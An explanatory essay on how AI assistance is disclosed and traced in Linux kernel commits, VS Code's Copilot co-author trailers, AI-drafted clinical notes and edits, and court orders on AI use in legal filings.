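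On 1 July 2026 the kernel developer Christian Brauner proposed shortening the kernel's trailer to "Assisted-by: LLM". In *[PATCH RFC] coding-assistants* (2026), Brauner complained that the project's history had begun to work like "a free advertising platform" for AI companies. The short form would still signal to reviewers that a change needs "careful review". Brauner would have preferred to drop disclosure, since most people outside the core group of contributors did not disclose their use of AI.

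Jonathan Corbet (2026), who maintains the kernel's documentation, replied with the original reasons for naming models. The project could find the commits made with a particular model if a court ruling on copyright went against that model, or if it turned out to tend to produce some type of security flaw. Corbet would not guess whether either use would ever matter. Both require the model's name, which the shorter label omits. Carvalho Chehab (2026) quotes Theodore Ts'o's practical objection that some developers work with unreleased models whose names aren't public.

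The next day, Jeff Layton went further and proposed removing the requirement. He argued that people followed the rule unevenly, that it advertised proprietary products and that its purpose was unclear. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, objected that the tag was already useful for many patches in the subsystems he maintains (quoted in Koolstra, 2026). He said the name of the model didn't matter ("make up a name"), as long as reviewers knew that someone had used one.

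Other reviewers found this signal too vague. Hildenbrand (2026) wrote that a missing tag didn't show whether or how a patch's author had used a model, and that even a tagged patch didn't show how. Someone in the thread also asked how much assistance required the tag, and distinguished a patch that a model wrote in one go from one that the developer had then carefully reviewed. Ts'o had already run into a more unusual case in March, in an exchange with Levin (2026). The code in his commit contained no model output, but the description quoted concerns raised by an AI review bot. The rule called for a tag when AI tools "contribute to kernel development", which seems to cover this commit, but most readers would assume the tag refers to the code.

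Some developers wanted the label to include more detail. Konstantin Ryabitsev had taught an agent to write "Assisted-by: LLM [design, codegen, tests]". A proposal quoted by Brauner (2026) added a comment after the label, ranging from "translate commit message" to "everything and I have no clue what any in here does".

On 22 July Corbet posted a tidied version of Brauner's change as *[PATCH] coding-assistants* (2026) and asked for signs of a consensus. Corbet also raised a problem with the existing rule. At least one maintainer was stripping the tags from patches before applying them, so a missing tag in the kernel's history doesn't necessarily mean that the contributor failed to disclose AI use. The project adopted the short form, which appears in a later version of the Linux kernel documentation.

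### How the dispute ended

The short form did not last. Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026), drawing on a report by the kernel news site LWN, says that the Maintainers Summit in Prague agreed on 8 October to drop the tag. Corbet told the meeting to enforce the requirement or abandon it. Levin, who had written the policy, posted a patch the next day to remove it. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) says that Kroah-Hartman also supported removal by then.

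Laurent Pinchart argued on the mailing list that the project still needed to set expectations about AI, even if some contributors would ignore them. Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, answered that developers should understand what they submit, whatever tools they use, and sarcastically suggested banning compilers. Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026) reports that Torvalds posted a series of patches written with Claude Code that same week. Levin's patch had not been merged by 16 October, but the current kernel documentation no longer asks for "Assisted-by", though it still bans sign-offs by AI agents.

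| Rule | Trailer | Names the model | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux 7.0 | Assisted-by | Yes | Expected, but not enforced |
| Linux, after the July proposal | Assisted-by: LLM | No | Expected, but not enforced |
| Linux, after the October summit | None for AI use | No | Summit suggested the cover letter instead |
| Apache draft | Generated-by, sometimes with Apache-ai | Yes | Voluntary convention |

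Developers at the summit still wanted to know how a patch was made. They suggested putting that information in the cover letter, the email that introduces a series of patches, where the contributor has room to explain. The reviewer then sees the disclosure when deciding whether to accept the patch. But a cover letter doesn't normally become part of the commits, so a programmer who finds a bug three years later won't see the disclosure in the commit message.

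LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a critical blog post, argues that it will be hard to tell whether a model introduced a defect. It also cites the US Copyright Office, which tells people registering a partly generated work to claim only the portions a human wrote. Both objections are partly valid, but the old trailer would have helped little with copyright because it did not record which portions of a commit a person wrote. Investigators tracing a defect can still search the public mailing-list archive for the cover letter, and most patches lacked the trailer anyway.

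### What a missing label means

Corbet counted 706 commits with the tag in the first test release of Linux 7.2, about 5% of the total. For Linux 7.3, up to the seventh test release, LWN counted 1,884 tagged commits out of 18,533, about 10%. The second count leaves out merges, which only join existing lines of work. The increase could mean that developers used models more, that they disclosed that use more often, or that the shorter label was easier to accept.

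Nobody knows how many untagged patches were also written with a model's help. LWN thinks the true share of assisted patches is much higher than 10%, and the graphics maintainer Dave Airlie guessed at the summit that roughly 90% of contributors now use language models. His figure counts contributors rather than patches, and many of them presumably write some patches without a model.

The tag's value as evidence can be worked out for any assumed level of use. Let r be the share of patches that had AI help and t the share that carry the tag, and assume that every tag is true. Then

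chance that an untagged patch had AI help = (r − t) / (1 − t)

If 10% of all patches carry the "Assisted-by" tag and half were written with a model's help, the lack of a tag lowers the chance that a patch contains a model's work only from 50% to 44%. If 90% of patches had help and 10% were still tagged, an untagged patch would have an 89% chance of containing a model's work. If half had help and contributors tagged nine in ten of those, 45% of all patches would be tagged, and the chance for an untagged patch would be only 9%. The tag could have been useful at that level of compliance, but the kernel was probably far below it.

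Some contributors had never read the disclosure rule. Others knew it but didn't disclose, partly because they feared a backlash against people who use language models. Torvalds thought many were ashamed to admit using them. Vlastimil Babka, another maintainer, wrote in a July 2026 message that contributors who disclose face extra scrutiny, which gives them a reason to stop. Those who don't disclose can deny using a model, and a maintainer who suspects them can't prove it.

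Babka's argument assumes that reviewers treat tagged patches less favourably. Kroah-Hartman had asked for the tag so that he could review such patches differently. This may well be good practice, but it gives contributors a reason to leave the tag off. Thomas Gleixner half-jokingly suggested the opposite label, "Not-assisted-by", and Arnd Bergmann said it would help decide whom to spend time helping. If that label did bring contributors more help, some would have a reason to add it falsely.

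All of these figures and opinions come from one project that works unusually publicly. They are weak evidence of how often a physician or a lawyer would disclose a model's help, and a lawyer under a court's disclosure order has different reasons to comply.

### Whether people remember what the model wrote

Even an honest contributor's label depends on their memory of what the AI did. For *The AI Memory Gap* (2025), Zindulka, Goller and colleagues had 184 people come up with ideas and elaborate on them, sometimes alone and sometimes with a chatbot. A week later, they asked the participants which ideas and texts had involved the AI. Participants attributed their work less accurately when they had used the chatbot, and least accurately when it had helped with only the idea or only the elaboration.

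Mixed work of this kind is common in programming, where a developer may decide on an approach and have a model write the code, or the other way round. But the experiment didn't involve code, clinical notes or legal drafts. Many developers commit code within hours rather than a week, while the gap between writing and declaring may be longer for clinical notes and legal drafts. To add a trailer, a developer only has to remember whether a model helped at all. Following Apache's advice to explain "what AI did and what you did" requires remembering much more.

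### Copilot as co-author in VS Code

Software could label a model's contribution when people forget or conceal it. Microsoft tried this in its code editor, VS Code, with a setting called git.addAICoAuthor, which credits Microsoft's own AI assistant by adding "Co-authored-by: Copilot" to commit messages. It's FOSS's *Typical Microsoft! Turns Out VS Code Was Adding Copilot* gives the fullest account. The setting arrived in version 1.110 in March 2026 and was off by default. A product manager then submitted a pull request to change the default to "all", and VS Code team member Dmitriy Vasyura merged it on 16 April. Microsoft did not mention the change in a release note or notify users.

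The "all" option covers any AI involvement, including inline (tab) completions. A developer who accepted one completion in a 300-line commit would share credit for the commit with Copilot, which would be accurate but misleading. Developers also reported false labels on commits they had made without Copilot, including some made with the editor's AI features switched off.

Developers had little chance to catch the error because VS Code added the co-author trailer after they had finished the commit message. The trailer didn't appear in the box where they typed. One developer replaced a message that Copilot had written with their own and still found Copilot listed as co-author.

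Accounts differ on which default users received. heise's *WTF* describes the change to "all", but when the magazine tested version 1.118 on a Mac, it found the setting at "chatAndAgent", which should leave out inline completions. A broad default can't explain the false credits, because no option should have labelled a commit made without AI.

Vasyura apologised for turning the feature on without enough scrutiny. In statements quoted in TechRadar's *'That is unacceptable in a professional development workflow'*, Vasyura denied any ill intent and said that some customers expect such labels on AI-generated code. Pull request 313931 set the default back to off in version 1.119 and was also meant to correct the faulty detection.

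A company that sells an assistant benefits when the assistant's name appears in millions of commits, so it has a reason to add too many labels, though Microsoft's motives may have been as ordinary as Vasyura said. Brauner's complaint about advertising applies here too, except that in VS Code the vendor's software added the credit. Kernel contributors had reasons to leave labels out, so an "Assisted-by" line that one of them typed is probably good evidence that a model helped. The reliability of an automatic "Co-authored-by" line depends on how accurately the program detects the model's involvement.

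The fix applies only to new commits. A false credit in an older commit stays unless someone rewrites the message, which gives that commit and every later one a new hash. Few teams are likely to do that to remove one line. A count of commits credited to Copilot in the spring of 2026 will therefore probably include some that Copilot had no part in.

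## What clinical records keep of the model's draft and the clinician's edits

The signature on a clinical note shows who takes responsibility for the text but not who drafted it, and the note has no commit message where someone could add a trailer. Finding out which sentences a model wrote usually requires an earlier version of the note, which clinics don't always keep.

### From the recording to the signed note

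An ambient scribe is software that drafts a note from a recorded visit. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes how speech-recognition software first turns the recording into a transcript that labels each speaker. A language model then drafts the note from this transcript, sometimes with information from the patient's existing record. The signed note goes into the electronic health record, the database that holds the patient's notes, test results and prescriptions.

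| Stage | What normally remains | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | Depends on the product | What people said |
| Transcript | Depends on the product | What the model had to work from |
| Model's draft | Sometimes a copy in the record system's logs or with the vendor | Which sentences the model wrote |
| Clinician's edits | Often no separate log, but software can work them out from the draft and the signed note | What changed, but not why |
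| Signed note | The full text, for years, as part of the medical record | Who approved it |
| Copies in later notes | The copied text, as part of those notes | Who signed the later note and, in some systems, where the text came from |

Recordings and transcripts have no common retention period. O'Kane and colleagues favour automatic deletion where appropriate. This protects the patient's privacy but removes the best check on the draft, because speech recognition makes errors that look plausible in print. In one test they describe, a dictated instruction to wear an orthodontic facemask for at least 16 hours a day came out as at least ten minutes. A model could summarise that transcript faithfully and the note would still be wrong, but someone who had only the transcript would find no discrepancy.

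Clinicians go back to the recording or transcript when they have it. *An Evaluation of AI‐Generated Clinical Notes in the OpenNotes Era* (Atiku and Olakotan, 2026) analysed 484 comments from online forums for clinicians. One commenter's AI scribe had written that the clinician quoted a percentage chance of cure, but the recording or transcript showed that the patient had been speculating.

*Jim Flynn and Alaap Shah Quoted in Healthcare IT News*, from the law firm Epstein Becker Green, lists transcripts, prompts, confidence scores and alternative recommendations among the by-products of AI tools. Each health system must decide which of these belong to the legal medical record.

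Some hospitals keep the model's draft. At the University of California, Irvine, the record system's audit trails preserved both the draft and the final text. Cho, Guo and colleagues (2026) used them to compare 71,173 pairs of note sections in *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation*. Companies can also hold such pairs. In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026), who all have ties to the scribe company Abridge, studied drafts and edits from 30,000 de-identified visits between 2023 and 2026. These archives serve researchers and developers, while a colleague who opens the signed note normally sees only the final text.

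O'Kane and colleagues cite a comparison of AI scribes in which most products required the clinician to copy the draft and paste it into the record. The hospital's software then receives the draft like any other pasted text. Only the vendor might still have the original, and someone would have to match it to the right note.

### Comparing the draft with the signed note

Comparing the model's draft with the signed note is the main way to find which parts came from the model. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation*, compared 62,811 pairs of draft and final note sections from the University of California's health system. Their software matched draft sentences to similar sentences in the final note and scored the similarity of each pair. It treated pairs that scored 97 or more as the same sentence and pairs that scored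 from 75 to 97 as edited. Draft sentences without a match counted as dropped, and final sentences without a match counted as inserted. A second comparison then found the words that clinicians had changed in the edited sentences.

A threshold meant to ignore trivial differences can miss an edit that reverses the meaning of a sentence. In the earlier example, the clinician changed "reports" to "denies" in "The patient reports chest pain when climbing stairs at home." If the score counts matching characters, as Joubert's does for Wikipedia, this pair scores 92 and the software correctly reports an edit. But if the clinician had instead inserted "no" before "chest pain", the pair would score 97.6 and the software would treat the two sentences as equal.

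Clinicians dropped 216,199 sentences, edited 52,542 and inserted 165,939. These counts probably understate how much of the model's content survived. If a clinician rewrites a sentence so heavily that the score falls below 75, the software counts the old sentence as dropped and the new one as inserted. The clinician gets credit for the whole new sentence, even if it makes the same point as the old one. The inserted sentences also include anything else that wasn't in the draft, such as text from a template or an older note.

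### The pilot at UC Davis

Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, report on a pilot at the University of California, Davis. In July and August 2024, 31 physicians used an ambient scribe for 7,545 notes. The scribe's vendor measured how much of each note they had edited, which amounts to

share changed = (words added + words substituted + words deleted) ÷ words in the final note

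Because of technical problems, the vendor could supply this figure for only 960 individual notes, about 13% of the total. The median was 9.0%, and 143 of the notes (14.9%) had no edits. Physicians varied widely, with one changing 1.9% of the words on average and another 69.3%.

Taylor and colleagues describe the measure as the percentage of the model's words that physicians changed, but the formula also counts additions. If a physician keeps every word of a 200-word draft and adds 50 more, the formula gives 50 ÷ 250, or 20% changed.

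The physicians also checked 356 drafts for errors, usually within hours of the visit. The most common problem was omission, which affected 64 drafts (18%). Forty-one drafts (11.5%) had hallucinations, meaning statements about things nobody had discussed. Thirty-three (9.3%) had accidental inclusions, which are real parts of the conversation that the draft got wrong or attributed to the wrong person. In one case, the draft listed a spouse's anxiety medication as the patient's. Four drafts (1.1%) showed bias. Nineteen drafts (5.3%) had an error that the physician rated 4 or 5 on a severity scale from 0 to 5, such as a false statement that the patient had diabetes.

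About two thirds of the checked drafts raised no concern, yet physicians edited 85% of the notes with edit data. The comparison is rough because the samples were different, but it suggests that physicians made many edits for reasons other than correcting errors. Taylor and colleagues did not link the error ratings to the edits, so we can't tell whether the physicians fixed the serious errors before signing. The physicians had also volunteered for the pilot and were judging notes from their own visits.

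### What clinicians change, and why

In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) read the edits in 200 notes from UC Irvine, written by 73 clinicians in 33 specialties. They divided the edits into 713 units, each an edit and the sentences it touched, and gave each unit one or more labels for its content.

| What the edit concerned | Share of edit units |
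|---|---|
| Procedures, tests and lab orders | 40.0% |
| Symptoms | 30.3% |
| Medication | 27.3% |
| Diagnosis | 25.9% |
| Past medical history | 18.9% |
| Social context | 17.8% |
| Name, age and other identifying details | 8.8% |
| Lay or technical wording | 7.2% |
| Abbreviations | 4.5% |
| Degree of certainty | 4.1% |
| Empathy and politeness | 3.1% |

So most edits concerned clinical facts rather than style. A typical edit replaced "one pump" of an epilepsy drug with "500 mg". The eight people who assigned the labels agreed only moderately (Cohen's kappa of 0.568, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so small differences between categories mean little.

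In *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, the same research group (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) asked 30 UC Irvine clinicians why they edit. Twenty-six wanted the note to look professional or be quicker to read. Twenty-five edited to add the detail their specialty needs, and 25 to meet billing, coding or legal requirements. Only 17 mentioned protecting the accuracy of the record, although edits made for the other reasons can also involve facts. For example, an insurer may not approve an operation until the surgeon adds how many weeks of physical therapy the patient tried.

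Legal caution also affects the wording. One clinician had learned to write "low suspicion for lupus" instead of "it's not lupus", in case the diagnosis turned out differently. Zhou and colleagues found the same tendency in their larger sample, where edits to existing sentences made 3,440 note sections less certain and 2,516 more certain. The most common swap of one hedging word for another was from "likely" to "possibly". It is hard to say whether such an edit corrects an overconfident draft or just protects the clinician.

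The assessment and plan is the part of a note where the clinician interprets the findings and sets out what to do next. In the interview study, Guo and colleagues cite their own earlier analysis, which found that clinicians edited this part most heavily. Cho and colleagues looked for edits that replaced a patient's expression with its clinical equivalent, such as "high blood pressure" with "hypertension". The assessment and plan made up 34.2% of the sections but had 59.3% of these replacements.

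Other measures give a different ranking. Clinicians deleted more lay terms from the history of present illness, which tells the patient's story, than from the assessment and plan (18.75 per section against 13.24). They added more clinical terms to the assessment and plan (9.21 against 5.02). The direct replacements that Cho and colleagues counted also account for only about 1.2% of all deleted lay terms. It seems safe to conclude that clinicians cut from the patient's story and add to their own reasoning. This makes sense because a clinician may never say much of that reasoning aloud, so the model has little to work from.

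All these studies of edits come from UC Irvine or the wider University of California system, and several authors worked on more than one of them. Clinicians elsewhere may edit differently. In *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, which covers 248 notes, clinicians added a median of 50 words to each draft and deleted a median of zero. At UC Irvine, the total number of lay and clinical terms fell by more than a quarter between draft and final note. An emergency physician's signed note may therefore contain nearly all of the model's draft, and much more of it than a specialist's note.

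### What an edit or its absence can show

Comparing the draft with the final note can't show whether the clinician checked an unchanged sentence, skimmed it or never read it. In the forum comments that Atiku and Olakotan collected, one clinician wrote that they left most of their assessments and plans "as AI writes it". Cho and colleagues found four clinicians, out of 207, whose sections never showed a change in terminology. Those four might be careless, or might work in a way that suits the scribe.

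Timing data could help show when a clinician didn't read a whole draft. The emergency department study estimates that reading its 44,589 generated words would take 3.1 hours, or about 240 words a minute. At that speed, the median draft of 168 words takes 42 seconds. If a log shows that a clinician opened a draft of that length and signed it five seconds later, they almost certainly didn't read it all. A long delay is weaker evidence that they did, because someone can leave a note open for ten minutes while talking to a colleague. Experiments with planted errors are a better test of whether clinicians notice mistakes.

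An edit also doesn't always mean that the model made a mistake. Jeong and colleagues call an edit "ungrounded" if nothing in the model's input supports it, and they estimate that more than 45% of edited notes in their data contain at least one. For example, a physician may have seen a new lab result after the visit or remembered something a nurse said. Such an edit may well be right, but the model never had the information, and the edit can't be checked against the recording.

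This matters to anyone who uses edits to measure the model's quality. Jeong and colleagues trained models on edited discharge summaries, using simulated edits because real ones aren't public. Models trained on the unfiltered summaries produced more unsupported content. Filtering out edits that were ungrounded or reflected personal preference largely avoided this and kept much of the improvement from training.

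A comparison can also credit the model with a clinician's observation. Several clinicians at UC Irvine had learned to say things aloud so that the software could record them. When a patient points to a rash, one physician says that it is on the right arm. The model then writes this down, and the comparison attributes the sentence to the model, although the physician supplied the insight. Zou and colleagues draw the same distinction between words and insight for peer reviews.

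### When clinicians copy text into later notes

Clinicians reused text long before ambient scribes existed. They can paste a passage from an old note or carry a whole note forward to start the next one. Corby and colleagues (2025), in *Copy Tools in the Electronic Health Record*, cite earlier research in which 90% or more of inpatient service notes were copies or came from templates. They also interviewed 22 clinicians and students at one academic centre, who valued copy tools for saving time but knew that copying spreads errors. Some copied text despite feeling uneasy about it, to meet their organisation's documentation requirements.

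Comparing a draft with the signed note misattributes model-written text that a clinician copied from an earlier note. Suppose a model writes "The patient has diabetes" in a January draft, and the clinician signs the note without noticing that this is false. In March, a second clinician uses the model to draft a new note and pastes in the January history. The sentence isn't in the March draft, so the comparison attributes it to the second clinician. Once the second clinician signs, the sentence is in two signed notes and appears to be human-written. To trace it to the model, someone would have to find it in the January note and then in the January draft, if that draft still exists.

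Some scribes draw on the existing record when they draft, so the model could also repeat the erroneous January sentence in its March draft. A comparison would then correctly attribute the wording to the model in March but would not show that the claim began with a model in January.

Ambient scribes may reduce copying in some settings. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* found that notes written with AI in a network of emergency departments were less likely to contain copied text. Less copying would make notes easier to trace, because a new draft has a source transcript, unlike pasted text. But a single recording can produce a note, a referral letter and a summary for the patient. If the clinician corrects only the note, the same error may remain in the letter.

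### Ways to mark the model's text

Nargesi and colleagues (2026) warn that AI-generated and human-written content will blend in health records, and they review technical and policy solutions for tracing which parts the model wrote. The options include a disclosure in the note, tags added by the record system, watermarks, detectors and tamper-resistant logs. Each has to be affordable, keep the note readable and still work after text is copied.

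The simplest record is a disclosure, a line at the end of a note stating that software produced the first draft. Like a commit trailer, it applies to the whole text. It also becomes unreliable when clinicians copy text. If they copy a whole note forward, the new note includes the disclosure even if they write everything else in it by hand. Pasting only one paragraph leaves the disclosure out.

Software can store a similar label outside the text. FHIR, a widely used standard for exchanging health data, divides a record into "resources", such as a prescription, a diagnosis or a document. A Provenance resource can list the people and devices, including software, that helped create another resource. FHIR's vocabulary also includes a security label for data asserted by artificial intelligence. These labels suit structured data because they can attach to a single entry, such as a diabetes diagnosis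 that a model added to a patient's list. But systems often exchange a clinical note as a single document, and a label on the whole document is no more precise than a disclosure line. Individual sentences normally have no identifier that a Provenance resource could refer to.

Tags on individual spans would be more precise. Some record systems already track copied text and can show a reader which note it came from, and a vendor could extend this to the model's sentences. The scribe would have to send its draft to the record system through a direct connection, because pasted text arrives without tags. The vendor would also need a rule for how to tag edited sentences, and the coding tools show how much the choice of rule matters. A record system's copy function could preserve tags within that system, but they would probably disappear when someone pasted the text into an email or another hospital's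 system.

Clutter is a serious problem for tags. If the UC Davis median is typical, highlighting the model's words would colour about nine tenths of an average note, and readers would soon ignore the highlighting. Highlighting the clinician's edits instead would be less distracting and would show where a person definitely intervened, but colleagues might assume that nobody had checked the rest. The tags could stay hidden until a reader asks for them, as in the blame views that programmers use.

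A watermark adds no clutter to a note, and it would survive if a clinician pasted in a long passage unchanged. But clinicians often shorten and reword drafts, which weakens the watermark, and a single sentence is usually too short for one to be detected reliably. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* lists later alteration among the limits of watermarks. A signed note that a clinician has partly rewritten is also harder for a detector to classify than the AI-generated medical reports in *The detectability paradox*, which a classifier recognised with 98% accuracy and clinicians with 60%.

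A tamper-resistant log would store the draft, the edits and the signature as separate entries. Each entry would include a hash of the one before, so changing an old entry would break the chain from that point on. If the hospital also stored the latest hash with an outside party, nobody could change earlier entries undetected. The note would look the same to readers. If the log also recorded each copy and its source, copied text would remain traceable. The March sentence about diabetes, for example, could be traced to the January draft.

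The hospital's main expenses would be connecting the scribe to the record system, controlling who can read the log and answering legal requests for it. Storage would be a smaller expense, since all 7,545 drafts from UC Davis would fit into about 25 megabytes even at 500 words each. The log would not reveal entries that were false from the start, and a signed statement about a commit has the same limit. Still, the log looks like the best of these options for tracing an error, because it preserves the order of events. Clinicians could include a short disclosure in the note so that readers know the log exists.

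### Telling patients

Many patients can now read their notes online, which raises the question of whether to tell them when AI was used. UC San Diego Health does so for a different task from writing visit notes. Its record system drafts replies for clinicians to send through the patient portal. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Should health systems disclose when they're using AI?*, messages based on these drafts include the sentence "Part of this message was generated automatically and was reviewed and edited by", followed by the physician's name.

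The health system's AI committee debated whether to include this disclosure, because clinicians already use other shortcuts without mentioning them and the disclosure might worry patients. The committee decided to include it partly because an AI-drafted reply may not sound like the clinician, and patients who notice could start to doubt that the messages they receive are authentic.

A patient can learn from the wording that a model took part and who is responsible, but not which part the model wrote. If the software adds the same sentence to a draft that a physician sends unchanged, "edited" is false and "reviewed" may be too. "Drafted with AI and sent by" the physician would be safer, though probably less reassuring.

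California requires healthcare organisations to include a disclaimer with AI-generated patient communications and to explain how to reach a human. The law exempts messages that a licensed clinician has read and reviewed, so an organisation that relies on the exemption needs some evidence that the review took place. A record showing only that the clinician clicked "send" on an unedited draft is weak evidence of review.

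Patients usually learn about the AI used for visit notes when someone asks permission to record. In research that O'Kane and colleagues cite, 81.6% consented after a brief explanation, but only 55.3% did after a fuller one that covered data storage and the companies involved. A hospital that keeps recordings and drafts to trace errors would have to include that in the explanation, and more patients might then refuse.

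## How legal drafts record and disclose the model's part

A junior lawyer may draft a legal brief, a senior lawyer may rewrite it, and the client may comment on it. The word-processor file can record these changes, but normally only under people's names. Lawyers usually file the brief as a PDF without its editing history, so the court has to rely on what they declare about a model's part in it.

### What tracked changes keep

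Microsoft Word stores each tracked change inside the document, with an author and a time. A simplified insertion looks like this:

```
<w:ins w:author="R. Okafor" w:date="2026-03-02T10:02:00Z">
  The claim is timely.
</w:ins>
```

Word labels each tracked insertion or deletion with an author's name and a time. The name comes from the account or settings of whoever is using Word, and users can change it. Deleted words stay in the file until someone accepts the deletion, which removes them permanently. Accepting an insertion keeps the words but discards the name and time. A finished brief with every change accepted therefore has no record of who wrote which sentence, although the firm's document system may still hold earlier versions.

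Tracked changes also miss some edits. If a person deletes words from their own pending insertion, Word removes them without marking the deletion. A lawyer who pastes in a model's paragraph and rewrites half of it leaves one insertion under their own name, and the tracked changes don't show the model's discarded wording.

Lawyers have good reason to clean a file before sending it to the other side, because old wording and comments can reveal their strategy. Word's Document Inspector removes metadata, the information stored alongside a file's visible text, and can replace the names on tracked changes with "Author". Word may also keep random numbers that mark text edited in the same session. These can remain after someone accepts the tracked changes, but they don't identify a person or show whether the text came from a model.

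When a lawyer pastes text from a chat window into a draft, the prompt, the model's name and any earlier versions of the answer stay with the chat service. Anyone who later wants to know what the model wrote needs that conversation, which the lawyer may have deleted.

### The name on a model's edit

Some drafting assistants run inside Word as add-ins. When an add-in edits text through Word's ordinary programming interface with Track Changes on, Word credits the change to the signed-in user. A program that writes revision labels directly into the file can put any name in the author field, including a model's. The recorded name therefore depends on how the vendor built the product, and lawyers have no shared convention comparable to the commit trailers used in code.

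If an assistant's insertion is labeled with the assistant's name, a lawyer can see who suggested it. Once the lawyer accepts the insertion, the label disappears, including the name.

### Logs of the writing process

A few prose tools record where text comes from as a person writes, much as coding tools do. Grammarly Authorship sorts text by source, such as typing, pasting or an AI tool. The writer can then share a report showing the proportion from each source and a replay of the writing. Like the coding tools, Grammarly Authorship can't detect when someone retypes a model's sentence from another window.

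HaLLMark is a research editor with a built-in language model. It stores the writer's prompts and the model's replies and shows how they relate to the text. Hoque and colleagues (2024), in *The HaLLMark Effect*, tested it with 13 creative writers and found that it helped them keep a sense of control and ownership over their text. DraftMarks, which Siddiqui and colleagues presented in 2025, is meant for readers. It uses a log of the writing to mark the finished text with eraser crumbs where the writer revised heavily and with masking tape or smudges where a model supplied the words.

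Neither research project tested court filings, and a sense of ownership is not the same as a correct label. A law firm would also hesitate to share such a log because it contains abandoned arguments and instructions to the model, the kind of material lawyers remove from their files.

### What courts ask lawyers to disclose

Federal judges began issuing orders on generative AI in 2023 in response to two New York lawyers submitting a ChatGPT-written brief with invented citations, according to Law360's *Judges' AI Orders Keep Trickling In As Fake Citations Persist*. Many of these are standing orders, which apply to all or most of a judge's cases, so the rules can differ from judge to judge within a courthouse.

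The simplest rules require filers to disclose only whether they used AI. In Miami-Dade County, Florida, an order in force since January 2026 supplies the wording: "Generative artificial intelligence was used in the preparation of this filing." The filer must also certify that they have checked the facts and citations. *AI Disclosures in Court Filings*, a guide by Benjamin, one of the county's judges, explains that Word's spell check and Grammarly's basic corrections need no disclosure, while Microsoft 365 Copilot and GrammarlyGO do, because they generate text. The guide ends with its own disclosure, from which a reader can't tell whether a model wrote one paragraph or nearly all of them.

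In Hawaii, Kobayashi's *Disclosure and Certification Requirements* also calls for "the specific AI tool that was used", which is roughly as much as the Linux kernel's original trailer recorded.

Two judges' orders explicitly cover text that a model drafted and a person edited. Wang (2025), in *Standing Order Regarding the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, requires a certification in every filing in her Colorado court, whether or not anyone used AI. The certification must be "signed by all individuals who contributed to the drafting of the filing". If a model drafted any language, "even if later edited by a human", each of them must certify that a person reviewed that language for accuracy and that the cited cases exist. Judge Berger's order, *In re* (U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, 2026), contains the same phrase about later editing. It also requires citations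 to "accurately reflect the contents of such authority", which covers real cases that a brief misdescribes.

Both orders thus follow the origin rule. Neither sets a point at which rewritten language counts as human-written, or requires the lawyer to identify which language came from the model. Wang's sample wording for a filing drafted with ChatGPT is narrower still, since it certifies that counsel reviewed "all cited authority" but doesn't mention the rest of the model's text.

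Other courts require filers to identify the passages a model wrote. In *Cowan v. Board of Immigration Appeals*, a 2023 case in Arizona, Judge James Soto ordered anyone who used generative AI to file a separate notice identifying "all specific portions (i.e., citing page and line numbers)" that AI had drafted "in whole or in part". In Pennsylvania, Magistrate Judge José Arteaga also requires filers to identify the AI-generated portions, according to Law360.

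The July 2023 version of Magistrate Judge Peter Kang's *Civil Standing Order*, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, requires lawyers to label any filing whose text they drafted with any use of an AI tool. They must also keep "records sufficient to identify, if requested by the Court, those portions" that the tool created or drafted. Kang separately requires records that prove compliance, and suggests keeping all prompts sent to outside AI tools. The Northern District of Texas has a similar rule, quoted in the lawyer Michelle Yeary's survey of AI orders. Lawyers must disclose the use of generative AI on the first page of a brief, and the judge may then direct them to disclose the specific parts.

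Canada's Federal Court's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Court Proceedings* (2024) calls for a declaration of AI use in the first paragraph of a document. Its sample declaration identifies "paragraphs 20-30". The duty applies when the AI's role "resembles that of a co-author", but not when the AI was used to "merely suggest changes, provide recommendations, or critique content" that a person had already written and could then revise by hand. A lawyer who takes over a case and inherits drafts of unknown origin must make "best efforts" to find out whether they include AI content.

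The strictest courts ban AI drafting. Yeary lists several, including the Western District of North Carolina, where filers certify that they used no AI beyond what is built into traditional research tools.

### A paragraph that two lawyers rewrite

Suppose a model drafts this paragraph for a brief about a faulty machine:

> The claim is timely. The limitation period began when the buyer discovered the defect in March 2024. The buyer sued within two years of that date.

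Okafor, a junior lawyer, pastes it into the brief and rewrites the second sentence. Lind, a senior lawyer, then rewrites the other two as one. They file this version:

> The two-year period ran from March 2024, when the buyer first saw the cracks. Because the buyer sued in January 2026, the claim is timely.

The longest run of the model's words left in the paragraph is "the claim is timely", but the argument is still the model's, because the model counted the time limit from the discovery of the defect rather than from, say, the delivery of the machine.

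If tracking was on, Lind's edits appear as deletions and insertions on top of Okafor's text. The file contains no record of Okafor's rewriting and no mention of the model. Once someone accepts the changes, the file no longer shows even which lawyer wrote what. The lawyers would have to answer each court as follows.

| Rule | What the lawyers must disclose | Whether ordinary records support the answer |
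|---|---|---|
| Miami-Dade | Use of generative AI in the filing | Yes, if the chat survives or Okafor remembers |
| Kobayashi | Use of AI and the name of the tool | Yes, on the same condition |
| Wang | Use of AI, human review of its language and real citations, signed by both lawyers | Use, probably; review, only by their word |
| Berger | As for Wang, plus accurate descriptions of the cited cases, without a stated need for both to sign | Same as for Wang |
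| Soto, in *Cowan* | Page and line numbers, probably of the whole paragraph | Only if the model's draft survives |
| Kang | Use of AI, with the paragraph identified on request | Only if the model's draft survives |
| Federal Court | Probably the paragraph number | Only if someone knows which came first, the model's draft or the lawyers' |

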